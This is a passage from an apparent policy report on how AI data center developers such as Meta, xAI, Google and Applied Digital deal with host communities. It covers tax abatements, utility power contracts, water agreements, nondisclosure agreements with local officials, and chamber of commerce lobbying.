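Henrico and Prince William could raise their rates because those rates were set by ordinance, which a board can change in its next budget. Morrow County's concessions are fixed-term agreements. Altoona, Iowa, is 13 years into a 20-year abatement for Meta's campus, and the deal in Festus, Missouri, fixes payments for 25 years. In these places, the shift that Vernon described cannot change the tax bill until the contract ends. Altoona's mayor, Dean O'Connor, has no regrets and would like Meta to build more.

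Google's first long-term exemption in Oregon expired in 2022, according to the Oregon Legislature, and some of Amazon's older data centers in Morrow County have joined the tax rolls. Northeast Oregon Now's *Big Property Tax Breaks Help Lure Big Companies to Morrow County* put Amazon's property tax there at $26 million a year. But a company that builds in stages can keep bargaining, because it can ask for an exemption on its next buildings while the first ones are coming onto the rolls. The county then has to weigh the new investment against its wish to be tougher. Amazon was in that position in Morrow in 2022, with four large data centers running and at least five more to offer. Vernon's mining company, by contrast, had already spent most of its money by the time the government turned against it.

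A state has more ways than a town to get around a tax agreement. In 2023 Virginia agreed with Amazon to extend its sales tax exemption for data centers, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*. The 2026 state budget kept the exemption but added a tax of 1.1 cents on each kilowatt-hour that data centers use, which lawmakers expect to raise up to $600 million a year, according to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*. A data center drawing 100 megawatts around the clock would owe about $9.6 million a year. Most of the money will come from facilities in Loudoun and Prince William, and the state will spend part of it in Arlington, Alexandria and Fairfax. A town that has signed away its property tax can rarely add a new tax to make up for it, because it can levy only the taxes that state law allows.

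## Power and water agreements

A town can waive a company's taxes on its own authority, but a utility and its regulators usually decide whether the company gets electricity. Their decision also affects people well beyond the host community, because everyone who buys power from the utility may end up paying for what it builds.

### How a large customer gets connected

xAI's first data center in Memphis went through the usual steps. The city-owned utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. According to MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025), xAI asked for 300 megawatts in two blocks of 150. MLGW and TVA studied whether the first block would make service less reliable for existing customers. xAI then paid for upgrades to the transmission system and for a new substation, and TVA's board approved the supply. xAI also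 agreed to cut its use of grid power when demand is high. The second block needed its own study, its own substation and another board vote.

A utility's study of a power request lets it put off a customer for technical reasons. xAI announced an expansion to a million chips before its first 150 megawatts had arrived. Mathews (2025) reports in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk's lofty* that MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowan, told the city council that the limit was "a physics problem, not a political problem". xAI had not sent him a formal request to study.

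A larger campus may need new power plants. The utility finances and builds them, then recovers the cost through customers' bills over several decades, along with a profit that regulators allow. To protect its other customers, the utility asks the data center company to sign a long contract with a minimum monthly charge, owed even if the data center uses little power. The contract may also require a payment if the company leaves early. If the company is a subsidiary with few assets, the utility may want a parent guaranty, in which its parent company promises to pay if the subsidiary doesn't.

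Who has to approve all this depends on who owns the utility.

| Utility | Who approves | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned, such as Entergy Louisiana | State utility commission | Voters in Louisiana and Georgia; the governor in most states |
| City-owned, such as MLGW | City council or utility board, and sometimes the wholesale supplier | City voters or their elected officials; the US president appoints TVA's board |
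| Cooperative | The cooperative's board | Its members, who are also its customers |

### When the customer leaves

Suppose a utility with a million other customers builds a $1.2 billion gas plant for one data center. It spreads the cost evenly over 30 years, and the data center pays the full $40 million each year while it stays. The contract lasts 15 years. If the data center leaves before then, its parent company must cover the unpaid cost, but only up to $400 million.

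| Data center leaves after | Unpaid cost | Parent company pays | Left to other customers | Per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $1,040 million | $400 million | $640 million | $640 |
| 15 years | $600 million | Nothing | $600 million | $600 |
| 20 years, after one extension | $400 million | Nothing | $400 million | $400 |
| 30 years | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

If the data center leaves when its contract ends, the other customers pay almost as much as if it had left after four years, because the parent company's promise ends with the contract. The utility also earns a return on the unpaid part of the plant's cost. If the data center left after 15 years and the return were 7 percent, the other customers would owe $82 million in the first year, including $40 million of the plant's cost and $42 million in return.

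The utility's customers would get a working plant for their money. If demand has grown, the utility might have had to build one anyway, and a half-used plant is cheaper than a new one. Otherwise, customers would be paying for a plant they don't need.

### Ten gas plants for one campus

Meta is building its Hyperion data center in Richland Parish, in rural northeast Louisiana. The company expects the campus to reach 5 gigawatts by 2032, according to Straight Arrow News' *Meta fights order to disclose job, power figures*. By comparison, New Orleans's peak demand in 2023 was about 1.2 gigawatts, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Doesn't Want Louisianans to Know*.

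Entergy Louisiana, an investor-owned utility with 1.1 million customers, has made two power agreements for the campus. The construction costs in the table come from The Lens and WRKF's *Entergy wants to fast-track $21B Meta deal* (2026), and Entergy's promised savings come from the Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026).

| | 2025 agreement | 2026 agreement |
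|---|---|---|
| Gas plants | Three, 2,262 megawatts in all | Seven, 5,278 megawatts in all |
| Contract | 15 years, with up to three five-year extensions | 20 years |
| Time to pay off the plants | 30 years | 20 years for four plants, 32 for three |
| Entergy's original price | $3.2 billion for the plants, $550 million for a transmission line | $21.37 billion for plants and other infrastructure |
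| Savings Entergy expects for other customers | $650 million | $2 billion |
| Public Service Commission | Approved it 4-1 in August 2025 | Will vote on December 16, 2026 |

Under the 2025 agreement, the data center's minimum charges should cover the plants' yearly cost throughout the contract. Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission, told commissioners that Meta was paying for all three plants. He thought it possible but unlikely that other customers would have to pay for them after 15 years, as Muller (2025) reports in *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval for massive Meta power project*.

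In BIZ Magazine, Larry Hand, Entergy's vice president for regulatory affairs, called the three plants planned for Meta's data center "a gift paid for by Meta" that could replace Entergy's aging plants in 2041 if Meta left. But the new plants will open in late 2028 and 2029, so they will be only about 12 years old by then, and on an even 30-year schedule customers would still owe more than half their cost. That could be a good price for plants Louisiana needs, but customers would still be paying for much of what Hand called a gift. Industrial customers, who would share any leftover cost, also objected to the plan, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025).

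Soon after the vote, in October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture in which funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital hold 80 percent of the data center. Meta now rents the campus on four-year leases and could leave as early as 2033. The venture also owns Laidley, the company that signed the power contract. Susan Stevens Miller, a lawyer for two groups that opposed the plants, described the consequences for electricity customers in a January 2026 filing, *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*. She points out that Meta promised its investors to make up any shortfall if it leaves and the campus sells for too little. Meta's guaranty on the power contract, however, has a cap.

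Miller also contends that no enforceable guaranty remains, because Meta is no longer Laidley's parent. That seems too strong, since Laidley still owes its minimum charges for 15 years and a guaranty doesn't ordinarily lapse when the guarantor sells the company it covers. But Entergy told the commission it had a legal opinion and never filed it, so the other parties could not check. Reuters' *Louisiana utility regulator denies request for probe of Meta data center deal* (2026) reports that the commission declined in February to investigate the financing.

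The 2026 agreement leaves a larger sum unpaid. Entergy expects to have paid off about 75 percent of the plants and batteries when the 20-year contract ends. In *Meta Hides Data Center Info*, a critique for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Arbaje (2026) puts the remaining quarter at $3.4 billion. Entergy estimates that if Meta leaves at that point, the benefit to other customers would fall from $1.9 billion to $991 million, or about 3.5 percent of total costs.

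That is a thin margin for a project of this size. In May 2026 Entergy raised its cost estimate for the 2025 project from $3.9 billion to $4.4 billion, and *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026) reported in November that one of the plants was over its original budget. An overrun of the same proportion on the $15 billion of construction in the 2026 plan would cost about $1.8 billion. Meta would bear part of that if its minimum charges rise with construction costs. Other customers could also do better than Entergy expects if the region needs the plants. David Dismukes, an energy economist who thinks Louisiana will benefit greatly from the campus, told Straight Arrow News that the region is already short of capacity. He also said Entergy has "no skin in the game", because customers pay for its mistakes. In 2009 Entergy abandoned a plan to convert its Little Gypsy plant to coal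 after spending roughly $300 million, and it recovered more than $200 million of that from customers, WRKF reports.

### What Meta and Entergy kept private

Nobody outside the companies can easily test these forecasts. Muller reports that Entergy did not ask the commission to approve its contract with Laidley and claimed the right to change the terms without permission as long as it gave notice. In the 2026 case, Entergy has kept confidential how steadily it expects the data center to run and has redacted most of its fuel cost estimates.

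Entergy also relied on Meta to justify the project. In 2025, when opponents asked for evidence of the promised jobs, Entergy sent them a link to Meta's website, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review*. The opponents asked a commission judge to make Meta join the case. The judge refused, partly because the opponents had not yet tried a subpoena.

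In the 2026 case, Chief Administrative Law Judge Melanie Verzwyvelt ordered Meta to document its investment, its permanent jobs and the electricity it would need, reasoning that this was "not a typical utility investment". Meta replied that the Louisiana Public Service Commission didn't need the information and that releasing it could expose trade secrets. The commission sided with Meta on August 12 by three votes to one, according to its *Minutes from August 12, 2026 Open Session* (2026).

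The electricity figure matters most, because it determines how many plants Entergy needs. With the 2026 plan, Entergy would have about 7.5 gigawatts of gas plants and 4 gigawatts of renewables for a campus that Meta says will reach 5 gigawatts. Solar panels don't generate power at night and a utility needs plants in reserve, which explains some of the gap, but outsiders can't tell how much without Meta's figures.

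The commission also shortened its own review of the 2025 agreement by voting before its judge could make a recommendation. In December 2025 it adopted the Lightning Initiative, an eight-month review process that follows an order by Governor Jeff Landry. The process drops the judge's recommendation and the usual competitive bidding. Commissioner Davante Lewis, who voted against it, said commissioners received the text minutes before the vote.

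Entergy also influenced the wording of decisions. WBHM's *Tracked changes* (2026) reports that Larry Hand wrote the motion to approve the 2025 agreement and emailed it to Commissioner Foster Campbell two days before the vote. The motion in the official minutes matches Hand's draft almost word for word, including a passage about Campbell's life. Lewis said he also receives drafts from companies and shares his own with them to check facts, but he objected to a utility writing a commissioner's praise for a project.

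These facts show that Entergy had great influence over its regulator, but they are weaker evidence that Meta controlled the commission. Entergy had its own reason to want the plants. Arbaje's group estimates that the 2026 projects alone would earn its shareholders about $8 billion over 20 years. Campbell openly wanted investment in a poor region, and the commission's consultants backed the 2025 plan after studying it for ten months. The subpoena dispute comes closest to showing control by Meta. A judge and consumer groups wanted the figures disclosed, but Meta kept them private without becoming a party to the case. Neither Richland Parish nor the parishes whose residents would share the cost had a vote on any of these matters.

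### Ohio's tariff for data centers

In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff for large new data centers served by AEP Ohio, the utility in the Columbus area. A tariff sets prices and conditions in advance for every customer of a given kind, so a company can't negotiate its own version in private. Under this one, data centers must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026). A data center that reserves 200 megawatts and uses only 100 therefore pays for 170.

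The rule discourages companies from reserving power in several places and building in only one. AEP Ohio said in 2025 that data center requests had fallen from about 30 gigawatts to 13 after the tariff took effect. But 12 years is much shorter than the life of a transmission line. The tariff also does not address the price of the power itself, which a data center can raise for its neighbors by competing for the same electricity, even if it pays every charge in its contract. Faivre and Cen report that AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of data center demand.

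Louisiana, by contrast, has continued to negotiate one contract at a time. In May 2026 the Louisiana Public Service Commission held a conference on guidelines for very large customers, but those guidelines are nonbinding (transcript, *Nonbinding Guidelines Related to Large Load Customers*, 2026).

### Generating power without the utility

xAI's second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, avoided most of the steps that its first one went through. In a notice of July 22, 2025, MLGW (2025) said it was "not supplying power to their supercomputer". The utility supplied about half a megawatt to the site under an ordinary service agreement, and it referred questions about the computer's power to xAI. MLGW's separate update says xAI had not made a final request for electricity there, so the utility had nothing to study. xAI relied on gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi,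 which became the subject of a lawsuit.

A company that generates its own power doesn't need a utility's study or a board's vote, and it has no reason to agree to cut its use when the grid is short of power. The remaining public controls are mostly air permits, zoning and the gas supply. Even at Colossus 2, xAI asked MLGW whether it could provide more gas. On-site generation does protect other electricity customers in one respect, since they can't be left paying for a plant that their utility never built.

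Many companies use their own generators only until the grid can serve them. xAI ran temporary generators at its first Memphis site while MLGW arranged the connection. *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026), a study of Georgia's data centers, describes the same practice elsewhere. When companies do this, the utility keeps its long-term say but can no longer delay the opening, which may be what the company cares about most.

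### Water

Data centers usually buy water from a local system, which the city often owns. A city council that wants the project may therefore also set the price the data center pays for water, and in most states no utility commission reviews the rates of a city-owned system.

A water agreement typically promises a capacity in gallons per day. If a town can treat 4 million gallons a day and promises a data center up to 1 million on the hottest days, it has committed a quarter of its treatment capacity, even if the data center uses far less for most of the year. If the town enlarges its plant and the data center then leaves or changes its cooling system, residents pay for capacity that nobody uses.

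Rogers and colleagues cite earlier reporting that Georgia data centers may need as much as 25 percent of a local community's water supply. They note that companies often choose sites south of Atlanta, where water sources are small. Their proposals include limits during droughts, higher rates for the largest users and public reporting of water use. Georgia has too little of this reporting to be useful. A city may also withhold the figures, as The Dalles, Oregon, did for years with Google's water use.

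Memphis has been more open. In its update, MLGW gives the size of the water main that serves xAI's first site and says the company pays the ordinary commercial rate. It also describes a planned recycling plant that would clean 13 million gallons of treated wastewater a day for xAI, a TVA power plant, a steel mill and others, reducing demand on the aquifer that supplies the region. MLGW, the city and TVA were already discussing a recycling plant when xAI arrived. xAI offered to build it at its own expense to save time, and the city sold the company the land. If xAI also owns the finished plant, a federal power station and a steel mill would depend on an AI developer for recycled water, and the city's control would rest on any conditions it attached to the land sale and the supply contracts.

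### Voting on the regulators

In November 2025 Georgia voters elected two Democrats to the commission that regulates the state's electric utility, the party's first wins in a statewide race for state office there in nearly two decades. *The Data Center Resistance Has Arrived* (Taft, 2025) quotes one of the winners, Peter Hubbard, as saying that data centers were "a very close second" to affordability among voters' concerns. Georgians had also faced years of rate increases, so data centers do not fully explain the result. Before the winners took office, the outgoing commission approved about 10 gigawatts of new capacity, largely for data centers.

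Louisiana's timetable is similar. Two of the five commission seats were on the ballot in November 2026, including that of the term-limited chairman, Eric Skrmetta. Entergy asked for a vote on the seven plants on November 18, after the election but before the new commissioners took office. Lewis believed the companies had chosen the timing for that reason, and he pushed for December because he thought eight months was too short for such a complex case. The December 16 vote still falls before the new members arrive. *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that opponents have asked a judge to stop it, arguing that the commission adopted its fast-track process without telling the public.

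The timing matters because an election can change a commission's future decisions more easily than its past ones. Once a commission finds an investment prudent, the utility has a legal right to recover its cost from customers. Logan Burke, who runs the Alliance for Affordable Energy, which opposes the plants, told WRKF that reversing such a finding is "incredibly challenging, if not impossible". New commissioners could still penalize Entergy if it mismanaged construction, or reject the next set of plants, but they would inherit the contracts their predecessors allowed.

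## Secrecy agreements and what residents can know

Louisiana residents could follow the case in which Meta kept its electricity figures confidential. In many host communities, however, secrecy starts before residents know that any company is looking at land there. Nondisclosure agreements prevent officials from discussing projects, and project companies with unrelated names hide who will use the site.

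### What officials promise

A North Dakota bill, whose text appears in the state legislature's *2026 Joint Standing Committee Minutes* (2026), defined a nondisclosure agreement to cover any term that keeps an agency from telling the public about a project, labels information about the project confidential, bars officials from commenting, or requires the developer's approval before they disclose anything.

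Actual contracts can go further. The Frontier, a donor-funded newsroom in Oklahoma, published the terms of several. In September 2025 the mayor and vice mayor of Coweta promised Beale Infrastructure not to reveal that talks were taking place or that they had signed an agreement. Anyone they asked to evaluate the information had to sign as well. If they broke the promise, the company could seek a court order and damages. The Frontier's dates show how long officials in four cities knew about a project before the public did.

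| City | Company | First official signed | Project became public | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claremore | Beale Infrastructure | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 |
| Coweta | Beale Infrastructure | May 2024 | October 2025 | 17 |
| Yukon | Beltline | May 2025 | August 2025 | 3 |
| Sand Springs | Google | October 2025 | November 2025 | 1 |

### Records and meetings laws

Every state has an open-records law, which lets people request government documents, and an open-meetings law, which requires councils and boards to deliberate and vote in public. A private contract cannot override either law. In *‘Out of the conversation’*, Turner (2026) reports that Chad Schnee, a lawyer who wrote a book on Pennsylvania's records law, considers data center secrecy agreements with towns unenforceable. Claremore's city manager, John Feary, defends the agreements, saying in Public Radio Tulsa's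 *Oklahoma’s NDA debate, explained* (2026) that once a city creates records about a project, the public can generally obtain them.

Residents can't request a public record unless they know there is something to request, and under Claremore's agreement, even the agreement's existence was secret. Conversations leave no document. Records laws also tend to exempt trade secrets, and Google's agreement with Sand Springs requires the city to tell the company when someone asks for records, which gives Google time to object. Even if a court would throw out the contract, an official may stay silent to avoid a lawsuit.

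Open-meetings laws have a similar gap, because they generally apply only when enough members of a public body gather to make a decision. The Frontier found that some Oklahoma officials who had signed secrecy agreements arranged one-on-one briefings to avoid those requirements.

### Meta's two names in Beaver Dam

A council can also vote in public on a data center project without residents being able to tell. Wisconsin Watch, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that this happened in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, a city of 16,000. In December 2023 the city's development corporation signed an agreement with Balloonist LLC that barred it from disclosing even "the existence of the project". In July 2024 the city council voted 12-0 for a predevelopment agreement with another company, Degas LLC. That November the council created a tax incremental finance district, which uses growth in a project's property tax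 to pay some of its costs. Neither meeting's agenda mentioned a data center.

The development corporation announced a "potential data center project" in February 2025, 14 months after signing. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that the state agreed that month to exempt the project from sales tax, in a contract that also used the name Degas. News reports linked Meta to Degas in April, and Meta announced the project in November, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Pledges $1 Billion to Build AI Data Center in Wisconsin* (2025).

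A resident who read every agenda would have seen an unfamiliar company name and could not have looked up how Meta had treated other towns. A public authority trying to learn where AI firms put their data centers would have had the same problem. Trent Campbell, who leads the development corporation, said the city was as transparent as it could be and that for months nobody knew whether the project would happen. That uncertainty was a fair reason for silence in early 2024, but a weak one by July, when the council was voting on contracts.

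### How common the agreements are

Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and his student Viktor Newby sent records requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data center. Of the 31 localities, 25 had at least one secrecy agreement with a data center company, according to the university's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. The count, published in April 2025, shows that signing is normal there, but not how long the secrecy lasted or whether it changed any vote.

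Pennsylvania's figures are lower. Turner reports that the news outlet The Center Square sent requests to 30 municipalities. Four of the nine with data centers on the state's fast-track permit list had signed secrecy agreements, while nearly all the others that answered said they had not. Spotlight PA (2026) found that county and state officials had signed them too, so a survey of towns alone would miss some agreements.

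### Applied Digital in Boyce and Harwood

Applied Digital, the developer that built in Ellendale, is also building a $3.6 billion campus in Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* reports that every member of the state-created board that negotiated the deal signed a nondisclosure agreement, as did at least five state senators and the parish assessor. The documents called the project "Project Lightning" or "Project Pixel". The board approved the deal on April 23, 2026, at a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May. At a heated town hall in June, residents learned they could not see the project's environmental study.

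Applied Digital's quiet period was shorter in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people near Fargo. Mayor Blake Hankey signed a nondisclosure agreement in July 2025, as did Fargo's mayor (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*). Fargo added terms so that it could still comply with the open-records law, but Harwood did not, MinotVoice reports. The project, a campus that Oracle will use, became public in August, and the council approved it in September. Applied Digital's Nick Phillips told legislators that the agreement lasted about six weeks, until the company entered permitting (Beach, 2026, *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*).

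### Google's water in The Dalles

Secrecy can also continue long after a data center opens. Google has run data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, since 2006. In September 2021 The Oregonian, a Portland newspaper, asked the city how much water the data centers used. The city refused, calling the figures a trade secret. The county's district attorney ordered the city to release them, and the city sued the newspaper to prevent that, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Google uses a lot of water in Oregon’s city of The Dalles*. The city argued that its nondisclosure agreement with Google forbade releasing the figures, according to Deschutes River Conservancy's *The Dalles sues to keep Google’s water use a secret*.

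Google paid the city's legal costs of more than $100,000. It also paid the $53,000 that the city owed the newspaper's lawyers under the late 2022 settlement, according to WaterWatch's *Google’s Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*. The records showed that Google's water use had nearly tripled in five years, to more than a quarter of the city's total.

Residents needed that figure before the council voted on a deal with Google. In 2021, a Google subsidiary called Design LLC offered the city $28.5 million in water infrastructure in return for tax cuts and a guaranteed water supply (Ehrlich 2026, *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more*). The council approved the deal about a year before the figures came out.

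This is a small decision, but it comes close to political control. The city resisted a newspaper and a district attorney while Google wanted secrecy, and it moved to settle after Google changed its mind. The city's lawyer said that state law required the city to protect a valid trade secret, but the city could have let the district attorney's order stand and left Google to defend the secret itself.

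After the settlement, Google said it would stop treating water use at its sites nationwide as a trade secret. But a Virginia water authority later blacked out the water volumes in its contracts for a planned Google site in Botetourt County, citing a nondisclosure agreement. A local news outlet sued to obtain the figures, WVTF (2026) reports.

### Why quiet helps business

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper found that corporations do best on issues few voters follow. He compared fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. While the public paid little attention, politicians and reporters relied on managers' expertise, and managers usually got the rules they wanted. Once voters cared, politicians had something to gain by opposing business, and managers' expertise counted for less.

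People care about a data center near their homes as soon as they hear of it, whereas takeover law gets little public attention because most people find it dull. A developer that wants to avoid attention therefore has to keep its project secret. The months of secrecy help the developer because opponents do better when they start early.

Menomonie, Wisconsin, fits Culpepper's argument well. Officials there signed an agreement with Balloonist in February 2024. Two months later the council unanimously defined "warehousing" in its land use rules to include data centers, which helped clear the way for one. Wisconsin Watch reports that the city announced a $1.6 billion project in July 2025, the mayor put it on hold in September, and the council reversed the definition in January 2026. Data centers had also become less popular nationally by then, so local attention may not explain the whole change.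 In Beaver Dam, the council had approved its main agreements before the announcement, and construction went ahead.

### The reasons companies give

A developer that needs several parcels will pay more if the owners learn who is buying, because the last owner to sell can hold out for a high price. Disney bought its Florida land in the 1960s through companies with unrelated names, and prices jumped after a newspaper identified the buyer. This is a good reason for secrecy until the developer has options to buy the land, which it usually gets before tax talks begin. The risk of higher land prices does not justify hiding tax terms or water use. It also hardly applies to Beaver Dam, where the governor and other officials identified the site for a major development in 2019.

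Companies also don't want competitors to know where they are going or how fast, says Tricia Braun, who directs the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition. An early leak could help a competitor secure the same power supply first. But Braun thinks the public should hear of a proposal once it is ready for elected officials to consider, a standard Beaver Dam did not meet.

Secrecy mostly helps the company when local governments compete for a data center. Fargo's mayor told KFGO that Applied Digital negotiated with his city until the company objected to Fargo's building fees and franchise fee, a charge on utility service, and switched to Harwood. Towns that cannot discuss their offers in public will struggle to hold out together for the same terms.

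Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, gives securities law as his main reason for secrecy agreements. A new campus can move a public company's share price, so officials who know about it early could break insider trading rules by buying shares. The risk is real for a company of Applied Digital's size, although a $1 billion project is unlikely to matter much to Meta's investors. Under federal rules, a promise of confidentiality is one of the things that can make trading on the information illegal, so the agreement is more a warning to officials than a protection for them. A promise not to trade, followed by an early announcement, would deal with the problem.

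Susan Bourgeois, Louisiana's economic development secretary, argues that companies tell officials more when they can rely on confidentiality. That is probably true of engineering details. But Louisiana's West Feliciana Parish negotiated a $10 billion data center without secrecy agreements and posted the contract, the water and power terms and the land appraisals online. Its president, Kenny Havard, would accept secrecy only for proprietary information. Microsoft stopped signing secrecy agreements with local governments in March 2026, Wisconsin Public Radio reports. These examples show that large projects can proceed without such agreements, but not how many companies would avoid a town that refused to sign one.

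### Consent after the terms are fixed

People consent to something when they know the terms and can still refuse. Residents can consent without joining every negotiation, since they elect officials to bargain for them, and a council that published its bargaining position would get worse terms. An open vote on the final deal can therefore be enough if residents see the terms early enough to object and officials can still change their minds. Boyce residents had no such chance, because the town hall came about two months after the vote.

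Harwood is a harder case because its residents did eventually vote. In November 2026 they voted 325 to 105 against a charter amendment that would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. Matt Gardner of the North Dakota League of Cities called this local decision-making at work. But Greenwood (2026) points out in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the amendment would not have affected Applied Digital's existing site. The mayor also rejected the idea that the vote was a simple referendum on data centers.

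Michael Swartz, who helped write the amendment, blames its defeat on an opposing campaign and a ballot summary that he says made it sound burdensome, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). A three-to-one margin is hard to explain by wording alone. Most voters evidently did not want tighter rules for the next project. Many may be content with the existing project, but nobody asked them about it while they could still have refused it.

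### Bans and limits

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have introduced bills to ban or limit secrecy agreements. By August 21, 2026, only Delaware's legislature had passed a data center transparency measure (Miller, 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*). The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026), introduced in May, would bar state agencies, counties and municipalities from agreements that hide data centers of 100 megawatts or more. It would also void such agreements, WBOC reports.

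On August 18, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro issued an executive order prohibiting nondisclosure agreements for data center projects, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office (2026). Turner reports that the order covers only agencies under the governor, so it does not stop townships from signing them.

North Dakota's bill would have let agencies revoke the permits of a developer that had signed a banned nondisclosure agreement. The state senate rejected the bill 32-15 on September 3, and one of its sponsors expects a similar one in 2027 (Beach, 2026, *Data center nondisclosure bill dies in North Dakota Senate vote*). Governor Kelly Armstrong had argued that existing records law was enough, but conceded that its enforcement was open to debate. Florida's new data center law still allows these agreements and lets companies keep their plans confidential for a year (Route Fifty, 2026,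 *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers*).

Other bills advanced only partway through their legislatures. Oklahoma's House voted 82-0 in March for a bill saying that no official "shall be required to sign" a nondisclosure agreement, according to OK Energy Today's *State House supports bill to stop data center non-disclosure agreements* (2026). Minnesota's bill cleared a House committee the same month, the League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements* reports. Utah's bill died when the session ended, according to the Better Utah Institute.

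Local governments can restrict nondisclosure agreements without waiting for the state. Big Rapids Township, Michigan, prohibits its officials and employees from signing them on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding. Pima County, Arizona, ends all secrecy 90 days before a public body votes, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. Commissioners in St. Louis County, Minnesota, rejected a ban on signing such agreements, 740 The Fan reports.

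A ban on secrecy agreements would not have prevented the secrecy in DeForest, Wisconsin, where nobody had signed one. Wisconsin Watch found that village staff were planning with the developer QTS by March 2025, seven months before the public heard of its $12 billion proposal. In November the village president told residents that board members had "just learned" of the project, although QTS had offered trustees private meetings about ten weeks earlier. A ban also would not reveal the company behind a name like Degas. *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, by Noël for the advocacy group Public Citizen, proposes that states also require developers to disclose who will own and operate each site. Pima County's rule comes closer to addressing both problems because it requires the county to release all of a project's details before the vote.

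## Local boards, business chambers and gifts

A company that says little in public still needs local people who will speak or vote for its project. Some support it because they want the investment, as the Memphis chamber of commerce did. Others do business with the company or have received money from it.

### How xAI came to Memphis

On June 5, 2024, the Greater Memphis Chamber, a private association of local businesses, announced that xAI would build a giant supercomputer in the city. The chamber's chief executive, Ted Townsend, would not say where, citing "global security concerns". Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, the council member whose district includes the site, heard the news on television that evening. Other council members found out that day or the night before, according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer*. Mayor Paul Young already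 knew, as did utility officials, who had signed nondisclosure agreements.

xAI had leased a former Electrolux factory of 785,000 square feet. The building already had industrial zoning, so the company didn't need the council's permission to use it. A request for a tax break would have brought public review, but xAI never made one. Young called this "the no-incentive route" and pointed out that xAI would pay its full property taxes. The chamber expected those taxes to reach as much as $100 million in the second year, according to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that covered the project with the Memphis outlet MLK50.

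Memphis therefore gave up no revenue, but no elected body voted on the project. This suited xAI, because months of tax talks would have delayed the computers, which Musk said were running 122 days after work began. Unlike Taylor County in Texas, Memphis also had no tax contract in which to set conditions.

Public agencies still had some decisions to make, mostly about air pollution. By September 2024 at least 18 portable gas turbines were running beside the factory without air permits. The Shelby County Health Department said it could regulate such machines only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days, and that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was responsible. The EPA said it was looking into the matter. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents, argues that the turbines violated the Clean Air Act. The health department disagrees.

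Residents had one chance to hear from xAI in person, at a health department hearing in April 2025. Brent Mayo, an xAI executive, read a statement and left before public comments began. In July the department granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines without publicly explaining its decision, and the law center appealed.

It is hard to say that xAI controlled the city council, because the council had nothing to decide. The case is closer to what Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision, although xAI didn't create the zoning that kept the matter off the agenda. Mayor Young had more room to act but chose not to. Asked about the project's future, he said such planning was best left "to Elon and his team".

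### The chamber's work for xAI

The chamber did much of the work of defending the project. It assigned a five-member team to xAI, promised the company "round-the-clock concierge service" and managed its public relations. It held no public meetings about the project but hosted at least 12 by invitation, where it described the benefits to Memphis. A former chamber president told ProPublica that she could not recall a similar effort for any other company, though none of xAI's size had come before.

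In June 2025 the chamber mailed a postcard to at least two neighborhoods near the site. It carried the logos of nine agencies that the chamber claimed had "regulatory oversight and authority" over the facility. Two of them, the city's utility and the state environment department, told reporters they had no such authority. The state department had issued only a permit for construction and stormwater. Five others oversee matters such as fire safety, zoning and whistleblower complaints. Only the health department and the Environmental Protection Agency clearly had power over air pollution, which worried residents.

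Bobby White, the chamber's chief government affairs officer, wrote the text. He said he had used the word "regulatory" loosely and wanted residents to know that xAI had consulted others before arriving. He had attended a heated town hall where he thought activists were misleading people about the turbines. White argued that xAI had essentially followed existing law, and that critics who wanted it to act differently should work to change the law. The chamber softened the claim in a webinar the next month, which showed the same logos under wording that mentioned "input" and "strategic alignment" as well as oversight.

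White's advice to change the law is reasonable, but it was hard to follow in time, because the computers were running before most residents understood what rules applied. If xAI did not ask for the postcard, as White said, then the chamber acted out of its own wish for investment, as Molotch's account of growth coalitions predicts. The chamber expected 500 well-paid jobs from xAI in a shrinking city, and White told one church audience that Memphis could not afford to lose such companies to Mississippi. But the chamber was also running xAI's publicity, so outsiders can't easily tell which of the chamber's statements were its own. Voters can't remove a chamber's leaders, and open-meetings laws generally don't cover private associations.

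### Officials with a stake in Morrow County

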